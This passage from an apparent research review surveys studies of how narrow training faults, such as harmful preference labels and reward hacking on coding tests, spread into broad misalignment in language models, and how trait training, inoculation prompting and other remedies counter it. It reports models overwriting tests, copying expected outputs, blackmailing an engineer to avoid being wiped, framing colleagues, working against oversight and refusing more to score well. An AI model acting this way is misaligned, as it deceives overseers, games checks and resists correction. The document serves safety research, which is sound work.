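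The more hopeful reading is that a small dataset had such a large effect because it shifted a broad disposition, which good training might shift in the other direction. The quick repairs support this. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any combination of topic and task brought misalignment close to zero, even when the bad examples had come from a different combination. Good behavior therefore spread more evenly than bad behavior had.

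But repair starts with a model that behaved well a few thousand examples earlier and probably still retains much of what it had learned by then. Teaching a model to behave better than it ever has may be harder. If training can easily improve a disposition, further training may also easily reverse the improvement, so good behavior that transfers widely will not necessarily persist.

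## How faults in the reward spread

The harmful examples in the narrow-training experiments were mostly answers for a model to imitate. In preference training, the fault can also be in the reward. The comparisons may mark the wrong answer as better, or the policy may find a way to earn reward without doing what the developer wanted. Either fault can change behavior in situations very different from the one where it occurs. The evidence on wrong comparisons comes from preference data, while most of the evidence on gamed rewards comes from coding tasks that a program checks.

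### Comparisons that mark harmful advice as better

Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started with two strong open reward models, one built on Llama 3.1 8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. The models' developers had trained them on 26 million comparisons. Puri and Prakash trained copies on another 1,000 comparisons, all about medicine or all about personal finance. Each comparison paired sound advice with plausible but harmful advice of similar length and marked the harmful advice as better. In one comparison, a parent describes a two-year-old's first seizure with a fever. The answer marked as better says a trip to the emergency department is usually unnecessary, and the rejected answer says a doctor must see the child that day.

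The researchers then tested the reward models on 799 new pairs that a different language model had written, covering eight domains. Before the extra training, neither reward model ever scored the harmful advice higher. After extra training on medicine, the Llama-based model scored it higher in 86.0% of pairs from the other seven domains, which included law, careers and home repairs. When trained on finance instead, it did so in 97.3% of pairs outside finance.

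On RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, the Llama-based model's overall score fell only from 83.8 to about 79, still above the untouched Qwen-based model's 77.9. A developer choosing between them by overall score would have picked the corrupted one. Its score on the benchmark's safety questions fell by 7 to 11 points but remained high. On the open questions from the insecure-code experiments, it preferred harmful answers only 17% of the time after medical training and 37% after financial training, so it had learned to prefer a certain kind of bad advice rather than harm in general.

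In this experiment, fitting wrong comparisons more closely made the damage much broader. After 10 of the 63 training steps, the Llama-based model preferred harmful advice in only 3% to 8% of pairs. All 1,000 comparisons were wrong, though, so the result doesn't show what a few mislabeled pairs in a large, mostly correct dataset would do.

Puri and Prakash took the language models that the reward models were built from and trained them on the same 1,000 pairs, using either SFT on the harmful answers or DPO on the full pairs. The table shows the share of all 799 test pairs in which each model favored the harmful answer.

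| Built on | Language model before | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model before | Reward model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 54–56% | 67–71% | 0% | 88–98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 46–47% | 30–31% | 0% | 92–96% |

They conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models, but the comparison with DPO isn't quite fair. They counted a language model as favoring whichever answer had the higher average log-probability per token. DPO, however, requires only that the harmful answer become more likely relative to the sound one than it was under the reference policy. If the sound answer was far more likely to begin with, it can remain more likely even after training meets that requirement. The reward-model loss requires the harmful answer to score higher than the sound one.

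The language models' written answers are more informative. The models gave misaligned answers to the open questions 1.2% to 8% of the time after SFT, but gave none in 800 answers after DPO. DPO had substantially shifted the Llama model's likelihoods without visibly changing its behavior on those questions, another case in which a policy's ranking of answers poorly predicts what it writes. Puri and Prakash didn't train a policy against their corrupted reward models, so it is unknown how much of the fault would reach a chatbot.

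### What a preference for politeness did to judgments of harm

To separate the effects of harmful content from those of narrow training, Puri and Prakash also trained each reward model on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was marked as better. After this training, the average gap between the Llama-based model's scores for sound and harmful advice shrank from 37.1 points to 3.0. The model still ranked most pairs correctly, but it now scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of pairs overall and 22% of medical pairs. When training updated every weight instead of a small adapter, the overall figure was 19.4%.

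Much of the shrinkage was a change of scale, since the standard deviation of the gap also fell about sixfold, from 13.3 points to 2.3. Dividing every score by six would have reversed no preferences and left an average gap of about 6 points, twice the actual gap. The average gap between sound and harmful advice fell from 2.8 standard deviations to 1.3. If the gaps were normally distributed, a mean 1.3 standard deviations above zero would put about 9% of them below zero, which is close to the share of preferences that flipped.

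The scale may shrink because the loss function heavily penalizes confident disagreement with the labels. Suppose a reward model rates every pair of answers five points apart and agrees with the new politeness labels 40% of the time, as the Llama-based model did. Its average loss is about 3.0, nearly all of it from the pairs where it disagrees with the labels. If it scored all answers alike, its loss would be 0.69. The quickest way to fit the new comparisons is therefore to become less confident about everything, before learning anything about politeness. The effect is even stronger with harmful pairs, since a 37-point gap in the wrong direction gives a loss of about 37 on that pair. This is consistent with the harmful runs, where the model's internal representations of sound and harmful advice first moved close together and only later swapped places.

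A uniform change of scale doesn't affect best-of-*n*, which uses only the ranking. It matters in RLHF if the developer keeps the same KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, because dividing all rewards by six has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying $\beta$ by six. It also matters if the developer adds several reward signals together, as OpenAI does, because a scaled-down signal has less influence on the total. Benchmarks that check only which answer ranks first can't detect the change.

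The politeness experiment is direct evidence that fitting narrow preferences can erode a distinction the training data didn't cover. However, the politer answers were also longer, vaguer and more heavily hedged, and the harmful answers in the test contained more hedging than the sound ones. Some preferences may therefore have flipped because the model learned to favor hedging, and the researchers found that its scores did become more sensitive to it. The erosion was also partial, since training on polite medical advice blurred the model's judgments about advice but not about praising dictators. On the open questions, the average gap fell from 31.8 points to 6.6 and its standard deviation from 13.6 to 2.5, so the gap grew slightly relative to its spread. The model preferred the harmful answer in only 0.1% of those pairs.

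### Cheating on tests that a program checks

Reward hacking means earning reward without doing the intended task, for example by making a program stop before its tests run. It can happen without any preference data. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey that automatic checks test only the outcome, not how the model reached it, even though they look more objective than a learned reward model.

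*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), from Anthropic, is the best-known study of how such cheating spreads. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on real coding tasks they could cheat on. Models that learned to cheat also began to misbehave in other ways that the training had not rewarded, including cooperating with malicious users and working against human oversight.

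Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems whose tests they had made incorrect, with a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat. In most runs, the model learned to cheat nearly all the time within 24 training steps. As it did, it also misbehaved more in unrelated scenarios, for example by framing a colleague. Misbehavior did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat, or in models trained on a version of the tasks without loopholes, so the spread came from learning to exploit the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

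In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues fine-tuned models on demonstrations of low-stakes cheating, filtered to remove anything harmful, and GPT-4.1 still became broadly misaligned. The training used imitation, with no reward to optimize. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan, Woodruff and colleagues reproduced the result and found no such effect from a closely matched dataset without cheating. They also found some misalignment after training GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, which is hard to explain as the model learning to be dishonest.

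*Reinforcement Learning Amplifies Emergent Misalignment from Harmless Rewards* (Jørgenvåg et al., 2026) comes closer to preference training because a language model graded the answers. According to Puri and Prakash's summary, after a short initial round of SFT, reinforcement learning made open models more misaligned than SFT did on the same number of samples. Even rewards that seemed harmless had this effect. However, the grader followed written instructions and had not learned to score answers from comparisons.

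### A small share of bad examples, amplified by reinforcement learning

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) asked whether models learn to cheat during reinforcement learning or before it. Their task is an arithmetic puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model can solve the puzzle or edit the files so that the test passes. Because a program can also check the arithmetic directly, the researchers always knew the true reward.

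Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the test, including the roughly 1.2% in which o4-mini had cheated. The fine-tuned models hardly ever cheated at first, but several began to within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and Qwen2.5-7B eventually cheated on 96% of problems. Llama 3.1 8B did not learn to cheat. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, it did not learn to cheat either, and it solved more puzzles than under any other remedy they tried.

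The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before any of this training to 38% after it. In the puzzles the model had overwritten the test, while on HumanEval it copied the expected outputs into its code. This shows cheating spreading to other coding tasks, though not to other kinds of misconduct.

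It is also an unusually clear example of harm that depended on both optimization and data content. The same reinforcement learning that was harmless after clean fine-tuning was disastrous after fine-tuning with 1.2% contamination. The effect of the contamination was almost invisible until reinforcement learning amplified it.

### Repair on chat prompts

MacDiarmid and colleagues tried to correct their cheating models with RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that this removed the misbehavior from chat-like tests, but that up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent. At 70%, a model that had misbehaved in 20% of agentic scenarios before the training would still misbehave in 14% of them.

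This part of the Anthropic study bears most directly on preference training. The fault came from automatic checks, but the attempted fix was ordinary RLHF, and it worked on the prompts it covered. More of the same training could hardly have improved the chat results, which gave no sign of the bad behavior that remained. Claude 4 failed in a similar way, when its chat-based safety training didn't prevent blackmail in agentic tests. In this study, however, the model had learned bad behavior in agentic coding, so the fix had to override a trained habit as well as fill a gap in training.

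How much misalignment remains after a repair varies widely. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then tried to repair it. After the longest repair they tried, only 0.41% of its answers to code-like prompts were misaligned. They used SFT for both the harmful training and the repair, and they tested the model with questions instead of giving it tools, so the two figures don't measure the same thing.

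### Telling the model that cheating is allowed

Inoculation prompting was a more effective remedy, though it left the cheating in place. Developers add an instruction during training that requests or permits the bad behavior, then remove the instruction when people use the model. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the spread of misbehavior by 75% to 90% in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiments.

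In a harmless example, Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without that instruction, the trained model answered in English, often in capitals. They think the instruction had already made Spanish unsurprising, so training put little pressure on the model to change its general tendency to use it. In training on insecure code, a control instruction with similar wording that didn't mention the unwanted behavior failed to prevent misalignment. The persona selection model leads to the same prediction, since cheating that the prompt permits is not evidence that the Assistant is dishonest.

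In the replication by Jose and Stastny, models that had been told reward hacking was acceptable learned to cheat but scored about the same on misalignment as models that had never cheated. Since they still exploited the reward, the result is strong evidence for the content view that how far the damage spread depended on what the cheating implied about the model. However, Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

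They also tried to teach the same lesson in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view, even under hostile questioning. Yet after it learned to cheat, its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had never seen the documents. A model's stated view of a behavior does not always predict how learning that behavior will change it.

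Inoculation also leaves the model able to show the behavior again under some prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. When they restored the prompt and asked unrelated questions, 11.6% of the model's answers were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if another model had written them. Training on written-out reasoning also helped, cutting the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning normally uses the model's own answers and often includes reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better at Anthropic than in many SFT experiments. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts were most likely to bring a behavior back when they put the model in an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training,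 whether or not the wording was similar.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has nevertheless used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6 and, as a backup, Claude Mythos Preview. The paper proposes replacing the English instruction with an invented token that users can't type. In one test, a Qwen model was trained on reckless sports advice. Typing the English instruction then made it give misaligned answers 32% of the time if it had been trained with an earlier form of inoculation, and 0.1% if it had been trained with the new token. An attacker with access to the weights could still recover much of the misaligned behavior in two of the three models tested.

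It is unclear how well any of this would work for the faults typical of preference data, such as rewarding flattery. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a small model on math conversations in which the user was always right, which taught it to agree with wrong answers too. Telling it during training to "behave as if" the user's solution was correct reduced this tendency, but changing "behave" to "respond" made the instruction much less effective. Africa and Holmes ran a similar test on a larger Qwen model, which endorsed wrong answers 30% of the time without inoculation. An English instruction lowered this to 18%, while their new token lowered it only to 27%. Both experiments used SFT, so they don't show whether inoculation would stop a policy from learning to flatter when a reward model rewards flattery.

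## Whether training on good behavior spreads as widely

Training a model on insecure code, bad medical advice or gamed tests can make it behave worse in situations unrelated to that training. Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI tried to produce the reverse effect. They rewarded good behavior in a small part of a model's training and looked for improvement elsewhere.

### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

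The researchers described 15 traits and 12 domains. The traits include truthfulness, applying the same standards to every party, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction and shutdown. The domains include medicine, law, engineering and creative writing. A language model then combined traits with domains to write realistic conversations in which behaving well is hard, each with its own grading criteria. In one, a user writing a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the assistant cited earlier, and the assistant should plainly retract its claim about the trial. In another, a director wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots before a VIP visit in 50 minutes. Only a firmware update can change the brightness, and the assistant should avoid updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain.

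These conversations made up 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI's standard mixture made up the rest. A baseline model started from the same point and trained with the same amount of compute on the standard mixture alone. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607, with gains on all seven. Corrigibility rose most in relative terms, from 0.264 to 0.468, but remained among the lowest-scoring traits.

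The researchers then ran 53 other evaluations, on topics including deception, reward hacking, harmful requests and health advice. The trait-trained model beat the baseline on 44 of them, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 gains and 3 losses were statistically significant, and the other 20 evaluations showed no clear change.

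### Health data alone, and everything but health

Some of these evaluations were close to the training data. One of the 15 traits is pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate, which is nearly a definition of not reward hacking. One of the 12 domains is AI research, including alignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore trained two more models on narrower data.

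For the first, the 5% consisted only of health conversations. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention that OpenAI had already seen models trained on a lot of health data do especially well on alignment evaluations. The health-only model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, with 14 significant gains, one significant loss and an average gain of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, it scored 40.0% for avoiding cheating, and the baseline scored 13.6%. On an evaluation of broad misalignment taken from the insecure-code research, the difference was much smaller (87.7% against 84.0%) and not significant.

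For the second model, the 5% covered every domain except health and science. It still improved on health and mental-health evaluations about as much as the model trained on all 12 domains.

Both tests change the domain but not necessarily the trait. Admitting uncertainty about a diagnosis and admitting that a coding task is impossible are both forms of honesty. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and treat it as part of their hypothesis that a few broad traits lie behind many different evaluations. Their results are good evidence that rewarded traits carry over to new subjects and kinds of task, but much weaker evidence that a model trained in some virtues acquires others.

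### Other explanations for the gains

A model can score well on many safety tests just by refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of the time in everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. To check whether this explained the gains, the researchers looked only at prompts that neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by 0.110 on average on a scale from 0 to 1.

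But seven of those 20 evaluations measure the trained traits. The average gain on the other 13 is only 0.061, with almost no difference for scheming (0.002) or deceptive reasoning (−0.003). Any improvement on those two tests must therefore come mainly from prompts that at least one model refused. Refusing a task that invites deception may be the right response, but it isn't the same as doing the task honestly.

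Alternatively, the model may have learned to recognize tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 evaluations use prompts from real use of OpenAI's products, which should be harder to recognize as tests. The trait-trained model improved on 14 of these, so the gains aren't confined to artificial prompts. But its average gain on the 16 was 3.6 points, while its average on the other 37 works out to about 11.5. Perhaps the model had less room to improve on real prompts, or perhaps artificial tests overstate the benefit.

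The model might also have learned to hide misbehavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues had a monitor model check its reasoning and actions for misbehavior. Detection, measured as the share of bad cases caught times the share of good cases cleared, rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on scheming tests and slightly on two other sets, which counts against concealment. But in the same analysis, the rate of cheating on impossible coding tasks hardly differed between the two models being compared (49.7% and 47.3%). The main evaluation of such tasks had shown a large improvement, so the size of the benefit depends on how researchers run and score the test.

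The trait-trained model also solved 30.5% of the problems on a software engineering benchmark, compared with 23.4% for the baseline, and it isn't obvious why conversations about honesty and fairness would improve coding. The gap could be due to chance differences between training runs, which the study's error bars don't include because they cover only variation between test samples. Chance could also have raised the alignment scores. But separately trained models showed similar gains, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

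### What the experiment varied

In the most useful control for the question of tight fitting, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same 5% of data but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven. Both runs used the same prompts, so the gains came from rewarding the traits.

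The trait study therefore varied the content of the feedback, not the strength of optimization. It shows that the effects of good training can spread, but not that a tighter fit to the same feedback would make them spread further. To test that, researchers would have to fix the conversations and grading criteria, vary the number of training steps or the KL penalty, and check whether the gains on distant evaluations keep growing or peak and decline. The rewards also came from written criteria instead of comparisons, so the study isn't direct evidence about preference data.

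Del Pinal and colleagues found another sign that content matters when they compared four ethical constitutions. They trained some models on one category of safety examples and others on examples from all the main categories, and the constitutions ranked differently on general safety in the two cases. The constitution that works best when training covers the tested categories may therefore not be the one whose effects spread most widely. But with only four constitutions and one small model, modest chance differences could change the ranking.

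### Hostile prompts and harmful fine-tuning

Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested persistence by placing instructions to play a harmful character before each conversation. One character gave careless and misleading medical guidance. Over five health and mental-health evaluations, it lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144 (about 36% of the original) and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336 (about 74%). With a character that gave forbidden responses about mental health, the baseline kept 47% of its original score and the trait-trained model kept 93%.

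A helpful medical character raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the trait-trained model had not simply become harder to steer. Its good behavior held up against hostile prompts in this test, but its training had included health conversations, so the test doesn't show how it would respond to a hostile prompt in an unfamiliar domain.

In the other persistence test, the researchers fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice and measured how far their scores fell. The comparison model had not been through any reinforcement learning.

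| Evaluation | Fall without reinforcement learning | Fall after trait training |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Broad misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about goals and values | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behavior rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The trait-trained model learned to give bad medical advice almost as thoroughly as the model without reinforcement learning, at least on HealthBench, so it wasn't just slower to learn. But the damage spread much less. Its average score on the three evaluations outside health fell by 0.10, compared with 0.36 for the other model.

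Jagadeesh and colleagues caution that this comparison can't isolate the effect of the traits. The trait-trained model had also had a lot of ordinary reinforcement learning, which may itself entrench a model's behavior. If so, the result would be evidence that the amount of training matters, not its content. Repeating the test with the baseline that received only standard data would separate the two effects.

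### Is there one trait behind the evaluations?

If a single disposition produced most good behavior, models that did well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. The average rank correlation between pairs of evaluations was 0.107. This is weak on a scale from −1 to 1, but chance alone is unlikely to explain it, because shuffling the scores almost always gave an average correlation between −0.019 and 0.029.

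They also calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. It captured 28.2% of the variation. For shuffled scores, the figure was 15.3% to 20.8%, which shows how much one component can seem to explain by chance when there are only 13 models.

A simple calculation shows how far this is from a single underlying trait. Suppose one trait influenced all $k$ evaluations equally and everything else about them were unrelated. Every pair would then have the same correlation $\rho$, the trait would account for a share $\rho$ of the variation in each evaluation, and the first component would capture

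$$\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}$$

With $k = 33$ and $\rho = 0.107$, the trait would account for only about 11% of the variation in each evaluation, and the first component would capture about 13% of the total. The observed share is 28.2%, which is higher partly because of chance and partly because some groups of evaluations are correlated with each other. For example, two tests of whether a model notices missing information were strongly correlated, but two tests of reward hacking were not, even though they supposedly measure the same thing.

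Some of the shared variation could reflect general ability, since a more knowledgeable model makes fewer false claims. After the researchers removed the part of each score that ability predicted, the average correlation between evaluations fell to 0.063. In the remaining variation, a first component calculated without a given evaluation still predicted models' scores on it better than chance, with an average correlation of 0.165. The evaluations do seem to share something, but each mostly measures something else.

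Research on other models is divided. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that capability benchmarks with the same label rank models consistently, while safety benchmarks with the same label often don't. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks across 134 models and needed three factors to describe the results. One factor, strictness in refusing, was almost unrelated to another that included a test of truthfulness. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), by contrast, found that 37 alignment behaviors form a general factor. It tested all of them within one framework, and a shared format can make scores more alike, so the disagreement may partly reflect how researchers measure behavior.

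Weak correlations among finished models are compatible with the broad gains from trait training. Finished models differ in many ways, most of which may affect only a few evaluations, whereas a training run can deliberately push many behaviors in the same direction. The broad gains also could have occurred without a single underlying trait, if rewarding 15 traits improved 15 clusters of behavior that each cover a few of the evaluations. Training a model on one trait at a time would show how many evaluations each trait affects.

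### Stories about well-behaved AIs

A different OpenAI experiment found almost no useful spread. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) tested midtraining, or training on documents after pretraining and before fine-tuning. They used the stories from *Alignment Pretraining*, which take forms such as news articles, film plots and lecture transcripts. In one, an AI named Astra checks another AI's code and chooses to be open about what it finds. In a story from the opposite set, an AI that monitors code stays silent about a security flaw.

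The researchers started with a pretrained model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) about AIs that behave well, and another on the same number of documents about AIs that misbehave. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. None received safety training, because it could have masked the effect of the documents.

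The stories did affect answers to multiple-choice questions about the same kinds of situation. The model trained on stories about good AIs chose the best actions, followed by the model trained without stories and then the one trained on stories about bad AIs. The gaps were smaller than in *Alignment Pretraining*, and they shrank further on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less like the stories.

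On seven chat evaluations, the two sets of stories usually had similar effects. However, the model that had read about good AIs did better in a blackmail scenario, and the one that had read about bad AIs did better on a benchmark built much like OpenAI's trait conversations, with twelve domains and grading criteria for each prompt. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly, but their ranking varied by test. For example, the model with the good stories was the best of the three at not falsifying logs and the worst in a test about verifying long documents.

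In chat, models trained on either set of stories behaved at least as well as models trained without stories. Korbak and colleagues suggest that the stories made alignment a more prominent topic for the model, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. Without the bad stories as a control, the good ones would have seemed to work, because on two of the seven evaluations the model trained on them did substantially better than the one trained without stories.

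### Why the two OpenAI studies disagree

In the trait study, the language model earned rewards for its own answers, while in the midtraining study it read about other AIs' choices. Under the persona selection model, a graded answer from the Assistant is direct evidence about the Assistant's character, but a story about Astra is evidence only if the language model treats Astra and the Assistant as the same kind of character.

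The timing of the tests also differed. Jagadeesh and colleagues mixed their trait data into reinforcement learning and tested the model at the end of that stage. Korbak and colleagues tested their models after a further stage of training, which affected the scores more than the stories had. The trait-trained model did not go through a comparable stage. It resisted a round of harmful fine-tuning, but its gains might still fade during a long run of reinforcement learning on unrelated tasks.

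The negative result also covers only one kind of document and one point in training, and Korbak and colleagues say 340 million tokens may not have been enough. Later results are mixed. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work in which documents about a model's constitution improved its behavior as an agent, and the effects could persist through reinforcement learning. It also cites work in which the benefits were weaker when models had to resist active pressure.

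### From hundred-dollar gambles to astronomical stakes

Neither study can measure how far good behavior spread, since nobody can say whether coding is further from medicine than law is. Gambles are easier to compare because they can be ranked by the size of their prizes. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained models to be cautious with prizes of up to $100 and tested them with prizes up to 98 orders of magnitude larger.

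Risk aversion could limit the harm from an AI with bad goals. Such an AI might choose a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people over a risky attempt to seize far more. But developers can't train it on real choices about seizing power, so they would have to rely on caution it learned from small gambles.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, who later retested these methods, describe the target as an agent that values $x$ dollars at

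$$u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$$

For this agent, a coin flip between $100 and nothing is worth a guaranteed $38. Its utility can never rise above zero, and $1,000 already brings it to −0.00005, so larger prizes add almost nothing. If it has a chance $p$ of winning an unlimited prize and otherwise gets nothing, the gamble is worth

$$-100\,\ln(1-p)$$

That is $69 for a 50% chance and $230 for a 90% chance. If a misaligned AI really had these preferences, people could pay it a few hundred dollars to give up even a very promising rebellion.

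At astronomical stakes, the original Qwen3-8B chose the cooperative option about 2% of the time. Training on small gambles raised this to about 70% with SFT and 52% with DPO, while steering the model's internal activity toward risk aversion raised it to 39%. The caution carried over from small stakes to astronomical ones, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that fails to cooperate in 30% of such cases isn't a reliable failsafe.

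DPO was the only one of these three methods that used preference data. Its lower rate isn't good evidence against preference training, because DPO was trained on 600 comparisons, while SFT was trained on 1,000 worked answers. Zhang and colleagues also trained a reward model, which ranked suitably risk-averse reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time. As in the DPO experiments on summaries, ranking answers well was much easier than producing good ones.

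The 98-order-of-magnitude jump in stakes was also a smaller change than it sounds, because the test questions kept the same form and mostly contained larger numbers. Large stakes can even make the right choice simpler. In one test question, one option carries a 14% chance of losing $70,000 and the other a 22% chance. That loss matters so much to the target agent that it should take the 14% option, however large the prizes are.

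Changing the form of the question hurt performance more, so caution that extends to extremely large sums can still depend on how the question is asked. Dhoot and colleagues trained newer Qwen and Gemma models with the same methods, then altered the questions so that the model had to choose through a tool call, read odds described in words, or divide a budget freely instead of picking from a menu. Averaged over four such changes, the Qwen models made the intended choice only 46% to 57% of the time. Without the menu, models trained with SFT or DPO often answered in the format of their training data and put the whole budget on the gamble.

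Models that have not been trained on gambles can also become more risk-averse as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, a 2026 study, found that Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash valued small gambles at about 5% below their expected value, and gambles with an expected value of $10 million at about 15% below. This shift was in the safe direction but far too small. A model with a 15% discount would accept no less than a guaranteed $8.5 million in place of a coin flip for $20 million, while the target agent would accept $69.

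### Describing a character instead of showing choices

Dhoot and colleagues also wrote constitutions in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave each to a copy of the model as a standing instruction. They then trained the model, without the instruction, to match that copy's probabilities on 960 open-ended situations, none of which included a menu of gambles. With the best of 12 constitutions, each of the two Qwen models made the intended choice in 90% or 95% of the altered questions. Picking the best of 12 makes the method look somewhat better than it is, and on the Gemma models the ordinary methods did as well or better.

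On all four models, the constitution worked better when it described what kind of agent the model is than when it gave instructions for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually didn't help. This supports the view that content determines how far good behavior spreads.

But the amount of training mattered more than most details of the wording. The Qwen models improved early and then leveled off. The Gemma models barely changed for the first few million tokens, then improved sharply on a question format that their training had excluded. If their training had stopped early, the Gemma models would have gained little of the new disposition. This is some evidence that fitting good behavior more closely can make it spread further, although the models were trained to match a copy of themselves that had been given good instructions, not to fit preference data.

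The training also had unintended effects. All four models became more likely to prefer immediate rewards. The larger Gemma model was too cautious on every gamble near the point where the target agent would be indifferent, so it had learned to avoid risk without learning how much risk to accept.

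## Whether training close to a test carries beyond it

When a model fails a safety test, its developer can train it on situations like those in the test, but a better score is then weaker evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere. Anthropic faced this problem after Claude 4 blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues compared several remedies, some built almost exactly like the tests and others very different.

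### Correct conduct with and without reasons

In the blackmail test, the model handles email for a company and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads emails showing that an employee named Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose the affair, or it can accept being wiped, which the company's leaders have approved. Claude Sonnet 4's 22% misconduct rate covers this test and two others, one where the model can sabotage research and one where it can frame someone for a crime.

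The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) of similar scenarios. Sonnet 4 wrote its own answers, and a judge model removed every transcript that contained misbehavior. The misbehavior rate fell only to 15%.

The researchers then kept the same kind of scenario but changed the answers. They had the model generate answers with extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans, and deleted these instructions before training. With the instructions, the model reasoned more about ethics. In one transcript, it points out that altering performance data would falsify records, then decides to finish its assigned work and object openly. Training on the best set of such answers cut misconduct to about 3%, and a larger set of 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. Results were similar when the researchers limited each dataset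 to 8,000 transcripts, so the drop from 15% to 3% came from the answers, not the amount of data.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons in training answers matter more than the actions. The persona selection model would predict this. An answer that explains why cheating is wrong probably comes from a principled character, while an answer that just ignores a chance to cheat could also come from a character that was busy with its task.

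The first dataset may also have been weak for a simpler reason. Suppose the model already behaved well in 78% of the training scenarios, as it did in the tests. To write only its good answers, it would need to move by a KL divergence of just

$$-\ln 0.78 \approx 0.25 \text{ nats}$$

per transcript, and the transcripts averaged about 3,000 tokens. Almost everything in the data was text that the model would have written anyway. Answers written under extra instructions differ more from the model's usual ones, so training on them changes it more, whatever they contain.

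Another of the team's results fits this explanation. Training on highly aligned answers lowered misconduct more when the training prompts told the model to be ruthless. A model told to be ruthless would rarely write such answers, so it has to change more to produce them. The researchers didn't match their datasets on how far the answers departed from the model's own writing, so both explanations may be partly right.

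In one comparison involving preference data, the researchers selected transcripts by the score of the reward model they used for RLHF. This worked even worse than removing the transcripts with misconduct. They think the reward model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of how an agent should behave in these scenarios. If so, fitting a policy more tightly to its scores would not have solved the problem.

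### Three million tokens of advice

The researchers' most efficient remedy was to train the model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, with no agents involved. In one, a cybersecurity architect for a power grid wants automated defenses to act on more of the network without human approval, because attackers move faster than the staff. The assistant declines to name a threshold. It asks why an earlier automated response cut off 47,000 customers, and it suggests letting the system act alone only where its actions are easy to reverse.

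| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, correct conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, correct conduct with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | about 1% |
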